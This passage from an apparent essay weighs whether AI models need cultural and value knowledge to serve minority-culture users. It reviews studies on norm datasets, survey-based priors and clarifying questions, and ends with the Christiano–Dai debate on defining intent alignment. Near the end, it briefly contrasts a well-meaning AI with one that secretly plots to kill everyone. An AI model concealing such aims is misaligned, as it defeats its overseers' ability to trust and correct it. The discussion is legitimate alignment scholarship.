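A critic of the argument from worse service can say that these failures are ordinary faults that better prompting or training would fix. Two fixes are good evidence for this, and neither taught a model what anyone values. An instruction to consider the user's background nearly removed the problem with units in the best models, and a vector improved answers about Russia without using any data about Russia.

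The critic shouldn't claim that prompting fixes everything. Varadarajan and colleagues got only small improvements from a step-by-step prompt, and even when the prompt stated the user's norms, the responses didn't address most of them. Prompts can also overcorrect. When Kazemi and colleagues told models to avoid gender bias, some natural wordings of the instruction made too many characters female and moved the results further from local opinion. Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming the country in the prompt made stories more alike and more stereotyped, though steering the model's internal state largely avoided this.

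Models also lack some cultural knowledge. They underestimated how much everyday norms differ between societies, and Eriksson and colleagues found that asking them in the survey's languages improved their accuracy only modestly. If the models do have this knowledge, nobody has found an easy way to bring it out.

One reply in defense of the argument is that knowledge can be necessary without being sufficient. A host who knows that a guest can't eat nuts, but serves a nut cake out of habit, still needed to know about the allergy to choose a safe cake. Likewise, a model's failure to use what it knows about Afghan greetings doesn't show that the knowledge is unimportant. *CultureForest* supports this reply, since models did better when they knew the norms and better still when the prompt supplied them.

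This reply is correct, but it leaves the defender with less evidence. The defender infers from the bad service that the model lacks the relevant priors, and the bad service doesn't support that inference when the model had the knowledge all along. The defender can still argue on theoretical grounds that reading intent takes cultural knowledge. But if models already pick up much of that knowledge from ordinary training text, the need for it adds less to the difficulty of intent alignment than the defender supposes.

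The defender's second reply is that the argument predicts that a system will fall back on a default prior. A system with poor expectations about a Honduran user should treat that user like someone from a bigger country, and Mor-Lan and colleagues found roughly this.

But the argument predicts only bad guesses about users whom the model can't identify or doesn't understand. When a question gives no sign of where the user lives, any system has to guess, and even perfect knowledge of Honduras won't reveal that the user is Honduran. In the CAPRI conversations, the models could identify the user and generally knew the right units, but they still gave the wrong ones, which the argument doesn't predict.

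The defender could widen "prior" to mean whatever expectations the model acts on, even when it knows better. A model that can name a user's country but ignores it would then have a poor prior. This would make the premise true of more cases, but the remedy in those cases would be to use existing knowledge more reliably, which does not strengthen the case for broad value knowledge.

However, the most convincing example of a model failing to use what it knows involves units of measurement, which are not values, so it is also the example furthest from the argument's subject. Answering a French user in Fahrenheit is inconvenient, but it isn't a mistake about what the user cares about. Miao and colleagues also tested vaguer expressions, such as whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening", which are closer to questions about what a person means. In three of the larger models, cultural hints changed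 only about 6 to 9% of these answers on average. There were no right answers to compare them with, so it isn't clear whether more of them should have changed.

The health questions come closer to values than anything else in these experiments, and prompting helped least with them. One explanation is that models are bad at connecting a request with something they read much earlier, which would be an ordinary fault. Another is that a model can't tell which norms matter to a question about treatment unless it understands why people hold them. That understanding would be a kind of value knowledge, and stating the norms would not supply it.

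Varadarajan and colleagues' results can't distinguish these explanations, because none of their prompts gave the reason behind a norm or pointed out which norms were relevant. If pointing out the relevant norms were enough to fix the answers, the models would need to attend better to the user. If the models also needed the reasons, the defender would have an example of value knowledge that a list of norms can't replace.

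## Whether more data closes the gap

The first half of premise 4 is that the data for some cultures may never be rich enough to give an assistant the priors it needs. How plausible that is depends on the kind of data. Suppose an assistant does a poor job when a Yorùbá speaker in Nigeria asks it to turn down a dinner invitation. "More data" could then mean three things:

- More text in Yorùbá would help the model read the request and write a natural reply. If Yorùbá speakers wrote the text, it would also carry some of their customs.
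- More recorded norms could supply the rule for how people there refuse an invitation.
- More examples of what Yorùbá speakers choose would show how many of them want to follow that rule. This is the most direct source of a prior.

If the improvement carries over to cultures or situations left out of training, the model has probably learned a general skill, though it may just have gotten better at the format of the test. Otherwise it has probably learned separate facts, and somebody would have to collect such facts for every culture.

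### More text in a language

For some peoples, language seems to be the larger problem. *AfriNORM* (2026) tested models on Yorùbá norms. In English, Llama 3.1 8B answered 85.9% correctly, Gemini 2.0 95.4% and GPT-5 98.5%, although the percentages imply only about 65 questions. All three did worse in Yorùbá. They chose the generic answer that ignores local custom about as often as in English, so most of the additional errors were different. This suggests that the models had trouble with the language, though a shallow grasp of the customs may also have contributed. More Yorùbá text would probably help them use in Yorùbá what they can already express in English.

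Training text has to come from the culture as well as be in its language. Uzor and colleagues point out that a Western test translated into an African language only measures whether a model can follow Western cultural logic in that language. Training text translated from English presumably has the same limitation. Bigger models are no substitute for text from the culture, since regional differences in *CultureForest* persisted as models grew.

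Borrowing text from a related language may also improve language skill more than cultural knowledge. *MET* (2026) trained a small model on moral reasoning in one language at a time and tested it in six. Training in either Korean or Hindi, which both put the verb at the end of the sentence, raised the model's score in the other by 2.1 points. *MET* concludes that transfer depends on similarity of language, not culture, but one pair of languages is weak evidence for that.

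*Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. A model trained on images and text about many cultures improved in nearly all of 17 languages that the cultural data did not cover. However, the training also included ordinary multilingual examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

### More recorded norms

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn to give better ones. They started from about 1,600 norms in 19 cultural groups, including Iran, the Philippines and the United States, and had language models write up to three scenes around each norm without stating it. In one scene, colleagues at a German office hand over a farewell gift, which by local custom the recipient opens right away. General-purpose reward models gave a higher score to an answer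 that thanked everyone warmly and saved the gift for later, while CRISP's model gave a higher score to opening it.

Yuan and colleagues then used the reward model to train three small models. They tested the models on NormCompass, a set of 222 questions about norms absent from the training data, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers from 1 to 5. They also used written answers from *CultureForest*, which are scored from −100 to 100.

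| Model | NormCompass before | NormCompass after | *CultureForest* before | *CultureForest* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.27 | 3.69 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.71 | 3.95 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 2.29 | 3.02 | 39.9 | 51.8 |

Training modestly improved scores on NormCompass. Afterward, Qwen3 4B only matched the untrained Qwen3 8B. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the answers used to train the reward model, so the models may have partly learned that grader's preferences. On *CultureForest*, only the weakest model improved much. A second reward, for basing the answer on the right norm, raised Qwen3 4B's score to 60.3 but lowered Qwen3 8B's to 58.8. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to badly formatted answers.

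The training carried over to new norms, but Yuan and colleagues tested this only within familiar cultures. They held no culture back from training, and they limited *CultureForest* to groups that the training covered. One of their sources of norms and *CultureForest* both draw on the Cultural Atlas, so the same norms may appear in both.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two models in *NORMCRAFT*. The first generates up to three norms that might apply to a request, and the second, which they left unchanged, reads those norms and answers. For a request for sunscreen advice, for example, the first model might describe what clothing people expect on a local beach. They trained the first model on 1,290 examples based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions.

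The main test used 483 questions from an existing collection called SafeWorld. Coverage is the percentage of answers that contain at least one claim matching the reference norm. The answering model in every row below is Qwen3.5 4B.

| Help for the answering model | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4 |
| Three recorded norms, found by keyword | 50.9 |
| Three recorded norms, found by meaning | 49.1 |
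| Norms from an untrained Qwen3.5 4B | 75.4 |
| Norms from an untrained Qwen3.5 9B | 72.7 |
| Norms from the trained Qwen3.5 9B | 76.8 |
| Norms from an untrained Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement required no new data. The 4B model gained 23 points when it first wrote down the relevant norms, so here too the model was largely failing to use knowledge it already had. Training added only 4.1 points for the 9B norm writer and lowered coverage by 2.3 points for the 4B one. When two people scored the answers to 50 of the questions, an untrained 9B writer with three examples in its prompt did about as well as the trained one (75% against 73%). The untrained writers did have some help, because the instruction for 291 of the 483 questions asked for a norm that somebody had violated.

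Looking up recorded norms didn't help. The list held only about 2,000 statements from the training data, so the right norm may often have been missing. This supports the defender's point that nobody can list a norm for every request. But the models could write many of the missing norms themselves, so a model may know the norm for a request even when the list doesn't include it.

NORMCRAFT, like CRISP, kept the test norms out of training but included other norms from the same countries. Its test of new norms therefore doesn't show whether the skill would transfer to a culture absent from training.

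In a third project, *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected their records by asking a language model, GPT-4o, for if–then statements about daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. They linked these into chains of events, such as the steps from a proposal to a wedding, and called the result a cultural commonsense knowledge graph. They then gave smaller models relevant parts of the graph to use when answering questions.

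On a multiple-choice test about Indonesia, the best version raised the average score by 1.2 points. On a test covering 13 Arab countries, it added 0.4 points, and most versions lowered the average. Some models changed much more, in both directions. With the Arabic statements, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 49.3% to 59.6% on the Arab test, while the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49.3% to 37.2%. Egypt was the only Arab country in the graph, and results this uneven are weak evidence about whether the gains transfer to the other 12.

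The graph helped more with stories. When Llama wrote English stories set in Egypt, annotators' ratings of cultural relevance rose from 6.3 to 8.7 out of 10, and all the other combinations of model and country improved too. Results for stories in the local languages were mixed.

This method moves knowledge from a large model, GPT-4o, to a smaller one, so it can't supply customs that GPT-4o never learned. Even for Egypt, annotators judged only 57% of the sampled English statements, and 13% of the Arabic ones, to be specific to the country. The method would probably do less for a people with far fewer written records.

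### Leaving a culture out

In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) gave models 12 examples from one Arab country, either in the prompt or through brief training, and measured performance across other Arab countries. After training, Gemma 2 9B gained an average of 22.8 points on multiple-choice questions, and Qwen2.5 7B gained 17.6.

Most of this apparent transfer probably came from learning to handle the test. Gemma had started at 34.6%, about chance for three options, while SILMA, a model built for Arabic that started at 70.8%, gained only 1.1 points on multiple choice. Examples from Indonesia or the United States could help with multiple choice as much as Arab ones. On a version that scored the probability the models assigned to the correct ending of a sentence, the same training added less than one point, while examples in the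 prompt added about three.

Arif and colleagues have better evidence of a general skill, because their training against false norms also worked for countries left out of the training. But that skill was judging claims about customs.

### Learning from what people say they value

Unlike recorded norms, which describe what is customary, surveys show how many people hold a view. In the World Values Survey, for example, 15% of respondents in Andorra said they were very interested in politics and 28% said they were not at all interested. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models to predict how a country's people answered this survey. The training data covered 46 countries, and the test included eight African countries outside that set.

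A score of 1 means the predicted and actual percentages are identical. For Vicuna 13B, training raised the score in the African countries from 0.756 to 0.869 on questions the model had seen for other countries. On questions about unfamiliar topics, the score rose only from 0.744 to 0.781. The training therefore carried over to new countries better than to new topics.

Most of the improvement in the new countries, however, did not depend on which country the prompt named. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country's name with a random one, Vicuna still scored 0.820, and the seven models kept 57 to 88% of their gain in the African countries. The models had mainly learned how people in general answer each question, which is a useful prior but would help little with a user whose community differs from the average. Every model also predicted smaller differences between countries than the survey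 recorded.

### How much data a prior is worth

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, measured the worth of a language model's guess about a new user by asking how many people someone would have to survey to do as well. They asked Qwen3 32B what a user would pay for various features, such as a hybrid engine or an hour saved on a journey. They turned its answers into a prior for a standard model of choice:

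P(user chooses j) = exp(xⱼ · β) / Σ exp(xₗ · β)

Here xⱼ lists the features of option j, β represents how much the user cares about each feature, and the sum covers all the options. Suppose each extra $1,000 in price lowers a car's value to the user by 1, and the user would pay $2,000 more for a hybrid. If the hybrid costs $1,000 more than an otherwise identical petrol car, its value to the user is 1 higher, and the user chooses it over the petrol car with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%.

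The researchers used seven datasets of people's choices among journeys, cars, beers and credit cards. For each, they fitted a statistical model to surveys of increasing size and recorded how many users it needed to overtake the language model's prior. Measured by log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, it needed roughly 6 to 40 surveyed users. Measured by accuracy, it needed at most about six, except for beer, where it needed about 65.

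On most datasets, the prior helped almost as much when the prompt described the task but not the user. Qwen's knowledge was mostly about what people tend to want from a car or a train journey, rather than what the particular user wanted.

Two of the datasets came from the same questionnaire, which researchers gave to car buyers in the United States and China in 2012–13.

| | US buyers | Chinese buyers |
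|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with an uninformed prior | 33.6% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy with Qwen's prior | 52.3% | 43.6% |
| Accuracy with the full survey | 64.1% | 50.1% |
| Log-loss with an uninformed prior (lower is better) | 1.101 | 1.100 |
| Log-loss with Qwen's prior | 0.989 | 1.150 |
| Worth of Qwen's prior in surveyed users, by log-loss | 7.1 | 5.7 |

Qwen's prior improved accuracy by 18.7 points for Americans and 7.3 for Chinese buyers, but the Chinese buyers' choices were harder to predict even with the full survey. The prior achieved 61% of the full survey's improvement for Americans and 53% for Chinese buyers, so the gap in service is much smaller by this measure.

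The log-loss results are less favourable. For Chinese buyers, Qwen's prior did worse than the uninformed one, although the difference was not statistically significant. It appeared to be worth data from 5.7 users only because the statistical models fitted to a handful of people were badly overconfident and did even worse.

A shortage of written material about China is not an obvious explanation, since Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is Chinese. The prompts also didn't give the survey's year, so Qwen may have been describing more recent buyers, and China's electric car market has changed greatly since 2013.

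A little data helps a lot on a single narrow task. An estimate of average preferences from 25 surveyed users was at least as good as Qwen's by log-loss on every dataset. On three datasets, observing one choice by the user erased the prior's advantage in accuracy. But a survey about cars is unlikely to help a general assistant with unrelated tasks, such as declining a dinner invitation.

### What a successful repair would show

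Suppose a company records how 25 Yorùbá speakers want to decline invitations, and its assistant then writes better refusals. A critic of the argument from worse service can say the company filled an ordinary gap in the assistant's information, like a missing bus timetable. A defender can say the company supplied value knowledge, because the records show what these people want and how they wish to treat each other. Both descriptions fit the same records, so the improvement can't settle the dispute.

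Premise 5 requires the missing knowledge to be demanding as well as to concern values. What matters is therefore how many records the assistant needs and how far each one generalizes. There are three main possibilities:

- The records help only with declining invitations. The assistant has then learned something close to a separate fact, and the total cost grows with the number of topics and communities.
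- The records also help with other requests from Yorùbá speakers, such as asking a relative for a loan. The assistant has then learned something more like a value, as the defender says, but each record does more work, so the knowledge costs less.
- The records also help users from other communities. The assistant has then learned a general skill at working out what people want, which is the cheapest outcome and the best one for the critic.

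Wide generalization is the best evidence that the assistant has learned values, but it also means that less data is needed to teach them, which is a problem for the defender. The defender's case is strongest if the assistant starts to generalize within a community only after seeing a great deal of data about it, and then needs almost as much data for the next community.

The cost of collecting data is a problem for the critic too. The critic may be right to call this an "ordinary gap", but filling it is still expensive if each community needs thousands of separate records. Perhaps nobody will pay to do that for a small community with few written records.

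Researchers could test whether more data closes the gap by training a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 choices from one community. At each stage, they would test it on the same topic, on other topics in that community, and on other communities. They would also need to swap the community's name, as Cao and colleagues did, to see how much of the gain is specific to that community. Before training, they should ask the model to write down the relevant norms, as Zhang and colleagues did with NORMCRAFT, so that they don't credit the new data with knowledge the model already had.

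## Whether asking the user closes the gap

An assistant that doesn't know how people in a user's community decline invitations could ask the user. According to the second half of premise 4, it would still need cultural and value priors. This claim matters because being able to ask is a main reason people expect intent alignment to be easier than full value alignment.

### What an answer is worth

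In the invitation example, the request alone leaves an assistant with the default prior 92% confident that the user wants a plain refusal. An assistant whose prior fits the community is 65% confident that the user wants an indirect one. Suppose each asks which kind the user wants, and that users' answers are right 90% of the time, because some people misunderstand the options or reply in haste. The answer "indirect" is then nine times as likely to come from someone who wants an indirect refusal as from someone who wants a plain one:

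odds after the answer = odds before the answer × 0.9/0.1

Under the default prior, the odds of an indirect refusal against a plain one are 0.04 to 0.45, or about 0.09. If the user answers "indirect," the odds rise to 0.8, which still leaves the plain refusal at about 56%, so the assistant would write a plain refusal anyway. It has no reason to ask a single question, since neither answer could change its choice. A second independent answer of "indirect" would raise the indirect refusal to about 88%.

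With the fitting prior, the assistant gives the indirect refusal about a 94% chance of being right after the user answers "indirect" once, and it would switch to the plain refusal if the user answered "plain". The table shows how often each assistant would write the right refusal for people in this community.

| Questions asked | Default prior | Prior that fits the community |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 65% |
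| One | 35% | 90% |
| Two | 87% | 93% |

Here, about one extra question can make up for not knowing the community. But the assistant with the default prior badly underestimates how much asking would help. It expects two questions to raise its accuracy from 92% to 98%, a gain of six points, while the real gain for this community is 52 points. On Christiano's account, an aligned AI considers how sure it already is before it asks, and a bad prior can make it confident in a wrong answer.

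A simpler assistant that always asked once and did what the user said would do better. It would be right 90% of the time without any expectations about refusals. The assistant with the default prior would also follow the user's answer if such answers were right more than 92% of the time, and a clear instruction such as "don't say no outright" is probably that reliable. So a bad prior mainly causes problems when the assistant decides whether to ask. One piece of evidence about the individual can help a lot, as it did in some of the *Agentic-Priors* experiments.

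Asking fails, however, if the assistant doesn't think of the right option. Suppose it asks whether the message should be formal or friendly. If people who want a plain refusal and people who want an indirect one choose "formal" equally often, the answer won't help the assistant tell which kind the user wants. An open question, such as "How would you normally put this?", is safer because the user can supply the missing option, but it still depends on the user realizing that the assistant doesn't already know.

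### When asking makes answers worse

Language models are often bad at asking users what they want. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) took ten existing tests, on subjects from competition mathematics to social situations, and had language models invent 100 users who liked things explained in different ways. One user with a medical question might want plain language and reassurance, while another might want technical terms.

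The researchers compared the answers of 21 models under three conditions: without any questions, after up to five questions to a simulated user, and with the user's full list of preferences. The score measures how much of the possible improvement a model achieved by asking:

score = 100 × (fit after asking − fit without asking) / (fit with full list − fit without asking)

The score was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29.0%), meaning that asking made the answers suit users worse on average in those cases. The percentage counts combinations, not individual conversations that went badly. The best combination, Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, scored only 40.3.

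Li and colleagues suggest that the models overcorrected, changing parts of their answers that had been fine. The models also asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But when models were made to ask a fixed number of questions, asking more improved their social reasoning and worsened their mathematics and science. Some of the drop in accuracy came from using preferences at all, since the models solved 65.2% of the problems without any preferences, 61.8% with the full list and 60.1% after asking.

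The test on social situations is closest to the invitation example. Asking helped 17 of the 21 models in that test, but none achieved 30% of the possible improvement. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the users' preferences may not be very realistic. In a check on 20 scenarios, the language models' judgments of which preferences mattered apparently matched the majority of human annotators only 61.5% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

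### Learning which questions to ask

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, used four of the same tests to develop a better way of asking, called CAPE. It works as follows:

1. Before meeting a new user, CAPE studies the complete preferences of many other users and learns which ones go together. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often want worked examples too. It summarizes each person's tastes in a short hidden description, z.
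2. For a new user, it begins with the range of descriptions found in the population.
3. It asks about a preference that it is unsure of, or one whose answer should reveal the most about z.
4. It updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule: P(z | all answers) ∝ P(new answer | z) × P(z | earlier answers).
5. After five questions, it predicts all the user's preferences, including those it never asked about, and passes them to GPT-4.1, which writes the reply.

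In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both whether they like a conversational tone. One does, so it next asks that user about humour, while the other strongly dislikes it and is asked about formal definitions. Each user has three preferences, and CAPE discovers all of them.

On a scale where 0 is a generic reply and 100 is a reply written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, CAPE averaged 80.8. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained by trial and error to ask good questions, averaged 68.5. It tended to ask everyone the same questions. In one medical example, it asked eight users the same three opening questions, none of which concerned anything any of them cared about.

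A method that asked no questions and assumed every user had the average person's preferences scored 75.5 on average, so most of CAPE's score came from knowing what people generally want. When Bose and colleagues removed what CAPE had learned about which preferences go together, its score stayed near this baseline however many questions it asked. When they kept this knowledge but chose the questions at random, CAPE needed only one extra question to do as well as the full version.

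This supports premise 4, since the questions helped little without background knowledge. But the task exaggerates how much asking depends on that knowledge. Each user cared about only two to four of the 20 to 30 preferences that might matter, so five questions would usually miss most of them unless each answer also revealed something about other preferences. For the dinner invitation, the assistant mainly needs to find out one thing. CAPE also stored the knowledge in only about 12,000 numbers, using little more than linear regression.

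The experiment gives no evidence about minority-culture users, because language models played the users and Bose and colleagues removed any preference that fewer than three users held. They also gave CAPE a fixed list of preferences to ask about, so it could not discover any others. What it learned from one population could also mislead it in another. For example, someone might reject a conversational tone out of respect but still prefer a story to a formal definition.

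### Whether models ask at all

Models often answer without asking even when they can tell that a request is unclear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. One of the ambiguous questions was when *MasterChef Junior* started in 2018, which depends on the country. When the researchers asked the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified about 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models simply had to answer, they asked for clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving them relevant passages to read made them ask even less often.

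The gap between recognizing ambiguity and acting on it may be smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the models also labeled clear questions ambiguous. A reply that gave both the British and the American date would presumably also count as not asking, although it might serve the user well. The newest models in the study were GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which are long out of date.

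Newer models still rarely ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) started with 250 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. For example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications could lose the word "summarize", or shrink to "Help me work on this article". The table shows how often models asked a question before answering.

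| Model | Goal unclear, details kept | Goal unclear, details missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, told to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% |

Some of the low figures in the middle column are reasonable, since a user who asks for "five bullet points" probably wants a summary. Answering without a clarifying question is harder to defend when the user has said almost nothing about what they want.

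Telling Qwen to ask questions made it ask much more often, but it asked about complete requests (42.8%) almost as often as incomplete ones. Training worked better. Zhang and colleagues had another model propose several questions at each point in a conversation, and tested them on a simulated user to see which drew out missing details. They trained Qwen to favour questions that obtained new information and led to a more complete answer. Afterward, it asked about only 5.2% of complete requests.

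So the models' failure to ask is weak evidence that they lack the knowledge to ask. The researchers attribute it to training that rewards immediate answers, and their remedy didn't teach Qwen what any community cares about. But the effect was much smaller on ambiguous questions from the collection that Su and Cardie used, where the trained model asked only 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. The training requests were all in English, and many of the missing details were things like format or budget, so the experiment doesn't show whether Qwen would ask how directly to decline an invitation.

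Models ask more in some settings than in others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models underspecified office tasks and a tool for contacting the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When GPT-5.2 asked, it was on average 43% of the way through its work. In programming, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested asked fewer questions than the task required, and that letting them reason first didn't make them ask more.

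People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied 100 conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure in Minecraft. When a phrase like "the previous one" could refer to more than one thing, builders almost never asked which. They placed the blocks, and the other person corrected them. They did ask about the task itself, such as whether to repeat a pattern on the other side.

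Guessing works well in Minecraft because a wrong block is easy to remove. A draft message is also easy to change if the user notices the problem before sending it. An AI agent that sends the message itself has more reason to ask the user first.

### Questions about culture

None of these studies tests questions about culture, and nobody seems to have measured whether asking closes the gap between minority-culture users and others. The closest evidence comes from experiments that give the model the information it would otherwise have to ask for. Miao and colleagues found that most of the models they tested chose units better once users stated their country. Varadarajan and colleagues found that the models they tested mostly ignored a user's stated norms, and asking doesn't help if the model ignores the answer.

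For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean websites and rewrote each one to make the missing context explicit. For example, one user had asked only whether there were more than "those 3 baby dragons", and the rewritten question named the game and the quest. Rewriting raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search helped GPT-5 less, adding 7.6 points to its score on the original questions.

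These gains probably overstate what asking could achieve. GPT-5.1 wrote the new versions using web search, so they may include details the users couldn't have supplied. There was also no comparison with users from another country, so the gains may not be specific to Koreans.

Even with everything spelled out, GPT-5 missed more than 40% of what a good answer required. Choi and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to gaps in cultural knowledge, by which they mean things like subway signs, local brands and television dramas. An assistant can't learn what a Korean road sign means by asking the person who wants to know, but it could look the sign up without learning anything about Korean values.

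How to ask also varies between cultures. When *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) had a model write a medical consultation in Hindi without cultural instructions, the doctor began with an open-ended question more typical of consultations in the United States than in India. The patient used formal clinical terms where a real patient would more likely speak of "burning in the chest". The test was small and used invented conversations, but it suggests that models may have a default way of asking questions as well as answering them.

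Medicine has long faced a parallel choice between teaching clinicians about particular cultures and teaching them to ask each patient. *Anthropology in the Clinic* (Kleinman and Benson, 2006) reported that robust research didn't support the large claims made for cultural competency. The main tool for asking is the Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of 16 questions in the American manual of mental disorders on topics such as how patients explain their problem and what support they have. *Efficacy pilot study of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* (Svamo, DeMarinis and Haug, 2026) reports that patients and clinicians in six countries responded well to a pilot version, and that Spanish-speaking families in an American trial engaged better with treatment after the interview. Its effects on diagnosis are less clear. *Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice* (Wallin, Galanti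 and colleagues, 2022), a Swedish trial of 256 patients, found that clinicians diagnosed depression in 42.1% of non-native speakers who had the interview and 26.1% of those who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and more diagnoses are not necessarily more accurate ones. A later Swedish trial, described in *Integrating the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview in the child mental health assessment* (Viksten Assel, Åhlén and colleagues, 2026), ended early after recruiting only 57 of the 248 participants it needed.

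Clinicians who are given good questions may not ask them, or may not ask them well. *Symptom vs context* (Silvius, Antezana and Ghane, 2024) reports that after a large Dutch mental health organization adopted the questions, clinicians used them in only 13.2% of first assessments. One clinician said the interview felt "like a checklist". Clinicians who rated themselves as more culturally competent recorded patients' answers more fully. This is weak evidence that asking well requires cultural knowledge, because the rating covered communication style and attitudes, not facts about particular cultures, and the association was modest and came from only ten clinicians.

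The second half of premise 4 therefore seems true only in a weak form. An asker needs some idea of what to ask and how to interpret the answer, and its questions work much better if it has a rough idea of what people tend to want. But a good answer can replace a lot of specific knowledge about a community, and much of the skill of asking seems general.

### Who has to do the explaining

Even if asking gave everyone equally good results, some users would have to answer more questions to get them. Suppose the default prior is accurate for most of an assistant's users, who get the right refusal 92% of the time without answering any questions. People in the community that prefers indirect refusals answer two questions per request and get the right refusal 87% of the time. Over ten such requests, they answer 20 questions.

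An assistant could reduce this burden by remembering earlier answers. But a user may want to decline a boss's invitation differently from a close friend's. Stored information can also do harm, as Fang and colleagues found with user profiles. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained to ask might collect personal information it doesn't need. This is a particular concern for people who would rather not reveal their religion or ethnicity.

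Some questions are also hard to answer. Svamo and colleagues report that some Swedish patients, especially those with limited Swedish, found the interview's abstract questions about identity and background difficult to understand. People may also never have had to describe their customs. A user who has always declined invitations indirectly might think of this as politeness, and answer "polite" when the assistant asks what tone to use.

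Direct questions may be unwelcome in communities where people prefer to leave some things unsaid. Asking "Do you want to refuse, or to pretend that you might come?" forces the user to say what an indirect refusal is meant to avoid saying. The user might politely reply, "Whatever you think is best." If such politeness makes users' answers correct only 60% of the time, the assistant would need six independent answers of "indirect" to raise the probability that the user wants an indirect refusal from the default prior to just above 50%.

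The assistant could also misread the answer. If it offers to make the message more polite, an Iranian user might say "No, please don't trouble yourself" out of taarof. Taking this literally would make the assistant more confident in the wrong refusal. It isn't clear how often people extend such courtesies to a machine, but when they do, the assistant needs to know the custom to understand the answer.

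The assistant could avoid these problems by writing both refusals and letting the user choose. The user then doesn't have to explain a custom or say outright that they want an excuse, and reading two short drafts is less work than answering several questions. But to write a good indirect refusal, the assistant still has to know what sort of reason the colleague would accept without taking offence.

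## Whether misreading a user is misalignment, and how much value knowledge is needed

According to premise 5, an assistant fails at intent alignment when it drafts a direct refusal for someone who wanted an indirect one, and preventing such misreadings takes knowledge so broad that intent alignment loses its advantage.

### Apples and oranges

Christiano gives the example of an AI that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, although the operator prefers oranges. The AI is trying to do whatever its operator wants, but it isn't trying to do the particular thing the operator wants, which is to buy oranges. Philosophers call these, respectively, the *de dicto* and *de re* readings of "trying to do what the operator wants". Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so by his definition the AI is aligned.

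The readings can also differ in the other direction. A shop assistant who earns a commission on oranges might bring this operator the right fruit, but would have brought oranges to an apple lover too.

On Christiano's definition, an assistant that honestly misreads a dinner message has made a mistake of competence. Learning more about the user's community would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. A defender of premise 5 who accepts this definition can't claim that misreadings are failures of intent alignment.

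Replying to Christiano, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah described the definition as a way to split the work into building an AI that tries to do what people want and then making it competent enough to succeed. Shah noted that people manage to be well-motivated helpers, but nobody knows how to derive the best behaviour for another person's goals. An AI that means well but makes mistakes also seems much less likely to cause human extinction than one that doesn't mean well.

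Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, found the split useful but objected to what people infer from it. Moving problems such as helping people understand their own values from "alignment" to "competence" makes them sound less urgent. Christiano agreed that a definition shouldn't settle which problems deserve attention. The defender could therefore reasonably drop the word "misalignment" and argue instead that an AI that means well but misreads much of the world's population is still a poor result.

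The defender could also define alignment by results. One forum commenter suggested that an AI is aligned with a person if that person won't regret deploying it, and a serious misreading would count against an AI under that definition. But the comparison in premise 5 must then define both kinds of alignment by results. If intent alignment means actually doing what one user wants, full value alignment must mean actually doing what human values require, and misreading anybody would count against that. Defining alignment by results therefore makes both kinds harder to achieve, but it doesn't make them equally hard.

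### Errors too grave to excuse

Dai also questioned whether Christiano's definition could cover every honest mistake. An AI might infer what its user wants with a hand-coded procedure that generally works but misses the user's objection to "mindcrime", the mistreatment of conscious beings simulated inside a computer. Dai thought some errors about values must be so severe that the AI no longer counts as trying to do what the user wants, but didn't know which ones.

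Christiano still considered this AI aligned, because it is trying to help but makes a moral error. He contrasted it with an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone, whose secrecy shows that it knows people don't want this. But he had no more formal definition, and thought there might be no sharp line between success and failure. Dai suggested measuring alignment by the share of all achievable value that an AI would bring about with unlimited computing power. Christiano replied that this would ignore errors caused by an AI's imperfect picture of people, although those errors matter a great deal in practice.

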